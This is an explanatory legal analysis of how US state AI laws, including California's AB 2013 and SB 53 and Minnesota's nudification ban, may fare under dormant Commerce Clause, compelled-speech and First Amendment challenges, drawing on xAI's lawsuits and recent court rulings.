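The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is the legal theory closest to the political complaint about the patchwork.

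xAI objected that Colorado's 2024 act would apply to any system that affected a single resident, wherever the developer built it. Pork producers made a very similar argument against California's pork ban in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court unanimously refused to strike down state laws merely because they have large effects elsewhere. Its main concern was protectionism, meaning laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. The state AI laws generally treat local and outside companies alike, and several of the developers that SB 53 burdens have their headquarters in California.

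A challenger can still ask a court to weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The court strikes down the law only if the burden is clearly excessive relative to those benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, by 5 votes to 4, but the justices disagreed about why, and six of them left the test available for future cases.

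An AI company might do better in court than the pork producers did because, as Frazier pointed out, it can't divide its training by state. But the frontier laws don't require a different model. In the earlier cost example, complying with all three took about 0.2 percent of the smallest large developer's revenue, and a judge weighing that against the risk of mass deaths would be unlikely to call it excessive. Most chatbot rules would also be hard to challenge this way, because a company can limit its compliance to users in the state.

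State rules on training AI models are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Tennessee's law, if Engine describes it correctly, would govern a model that people in 49 other states use. A challenge would also be strong if two states' laws truly conflicted. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks when Arkansas required straight ones, because a truck could not cross both states without changing equipment on the way. No two existing AI laws clearly conflict like this, and if two did, the court could resolve the conflict by striking down one of them.

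### Compelled disclosures

The main test of disclosure laws is xAI's lawsuit against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to summarize their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It claimed that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but found the company's trade secrets claim too abstract. He denied only temporary relief and the case continued, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* goes too far in calling this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

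xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In July, California argued that AB 2013 regulates "classic commercial speech" by giving consumers facts to compare products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Columbia University's Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, filed a brief in the case that month. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions about systems whose makers control most of the information.

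The dispute depends largely on how factual the disclosure is. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state needs only a modest justification to make a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. It needs a much stronger one to make a business express opinions. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the requirement made them take positions on contested issues. A list of data sources is more like the ingredients on a food label, though xAI could say that its choice of data is secret.

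The frontier laws require developers to disclose facts, such as a model's release date, and material that is partly opinion, such as a summary of its catastrophic risks. A developer could object that the state is making it call its own product dangerous. California could answer that the developer writes the assessment itself and may conclude that the risk is low. If the developer won, a court might strike down the requirement to publish risk summaries but keep the incident reports and whistleblower protections.

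### Limits on what AI may produce

Laws that forbid certain outputs face a stricter test than disclosure laws, because courts are suspicious of rules that restrict speech based on its content. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does.

The leading case challenges Minnesota's ban on "nudification," which took effect on August 1, 2026. The law prohibits companies from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. AI Challenge Watch's docket tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists the penalty as $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law bans too much protected expression. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in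 fight against nudify ban* (2026).

The district court denied xAI an emergency order on July 31 and an injunction on September 4. Judge Donovan Frank relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months after the governor signed the law and on its failure to show irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. A developer that plans to challenge a state law therefore can't safely wait until the week the law takes effect.

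On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so the judges may have doubted the law or only wanted to avoid harm while they considered it. The order may not protect other image-generator companies, because xAI's original motion asked the court to stop enforcement only against xAI, and since 2025 the Supreme Court has generally limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need.

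### What the challenges could remove

| Theory | Rules most exposed | What it would leave in force |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the FTC Act | Rules that make a model change accurate answers | Frontier laws and most disclosure duties |
| Dormant Commerce Clause | State rules on training; one of two contradictory laws | Rules a company can apply state by state; most reporting duties |
| Compelled speech | Risk summaries; possibly training-data summaries | Incident reports, whistleblower protections, general consumer law |
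| Restriction of speech | Bans on certain images or conversations | Audits, reports and duties that don't depend on content |
| Grant conditions | None directly, though states may agree not to enforce | Users' lawsuits, and every law in a state that refuses the money |

When a court finds one provision of a law unconstitutional, it usually keeps the rest if the rest can work without it. For example, the Ninth Circuit recently blocked a California social media law's rule on letting parents hide "like" counts from their children but allowed its limits on addictive feeds to take effect, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*. A legislature can also rewrite the provision that was struck down.

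None of these theories is likely to end the patchwork without an act of Congress. The Supreme Court could weaken it most by ruling that AI output has full First Amendment protection, which would threaten many deepfake laws and the chatbot rules on romance and emotional dependence in every state. Developers would still have to follow the frontier laws' incident and audit rules, and employers in Colorado would still have to explain automated decisions. The Court could also abandon its reasoning in the pork case, but all nine justices rejected the broad rule against state laws with out-of-state effects only three years ago.

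Until the Supreme Court takes a case, lawsuits may make state rules less uniform. An appeals court's decision binds only the federal courts in its own region. If the Eighth Circuit struck down Minnesota's ban and the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar one in California, the developer of an image generator would face different rules in the two states.
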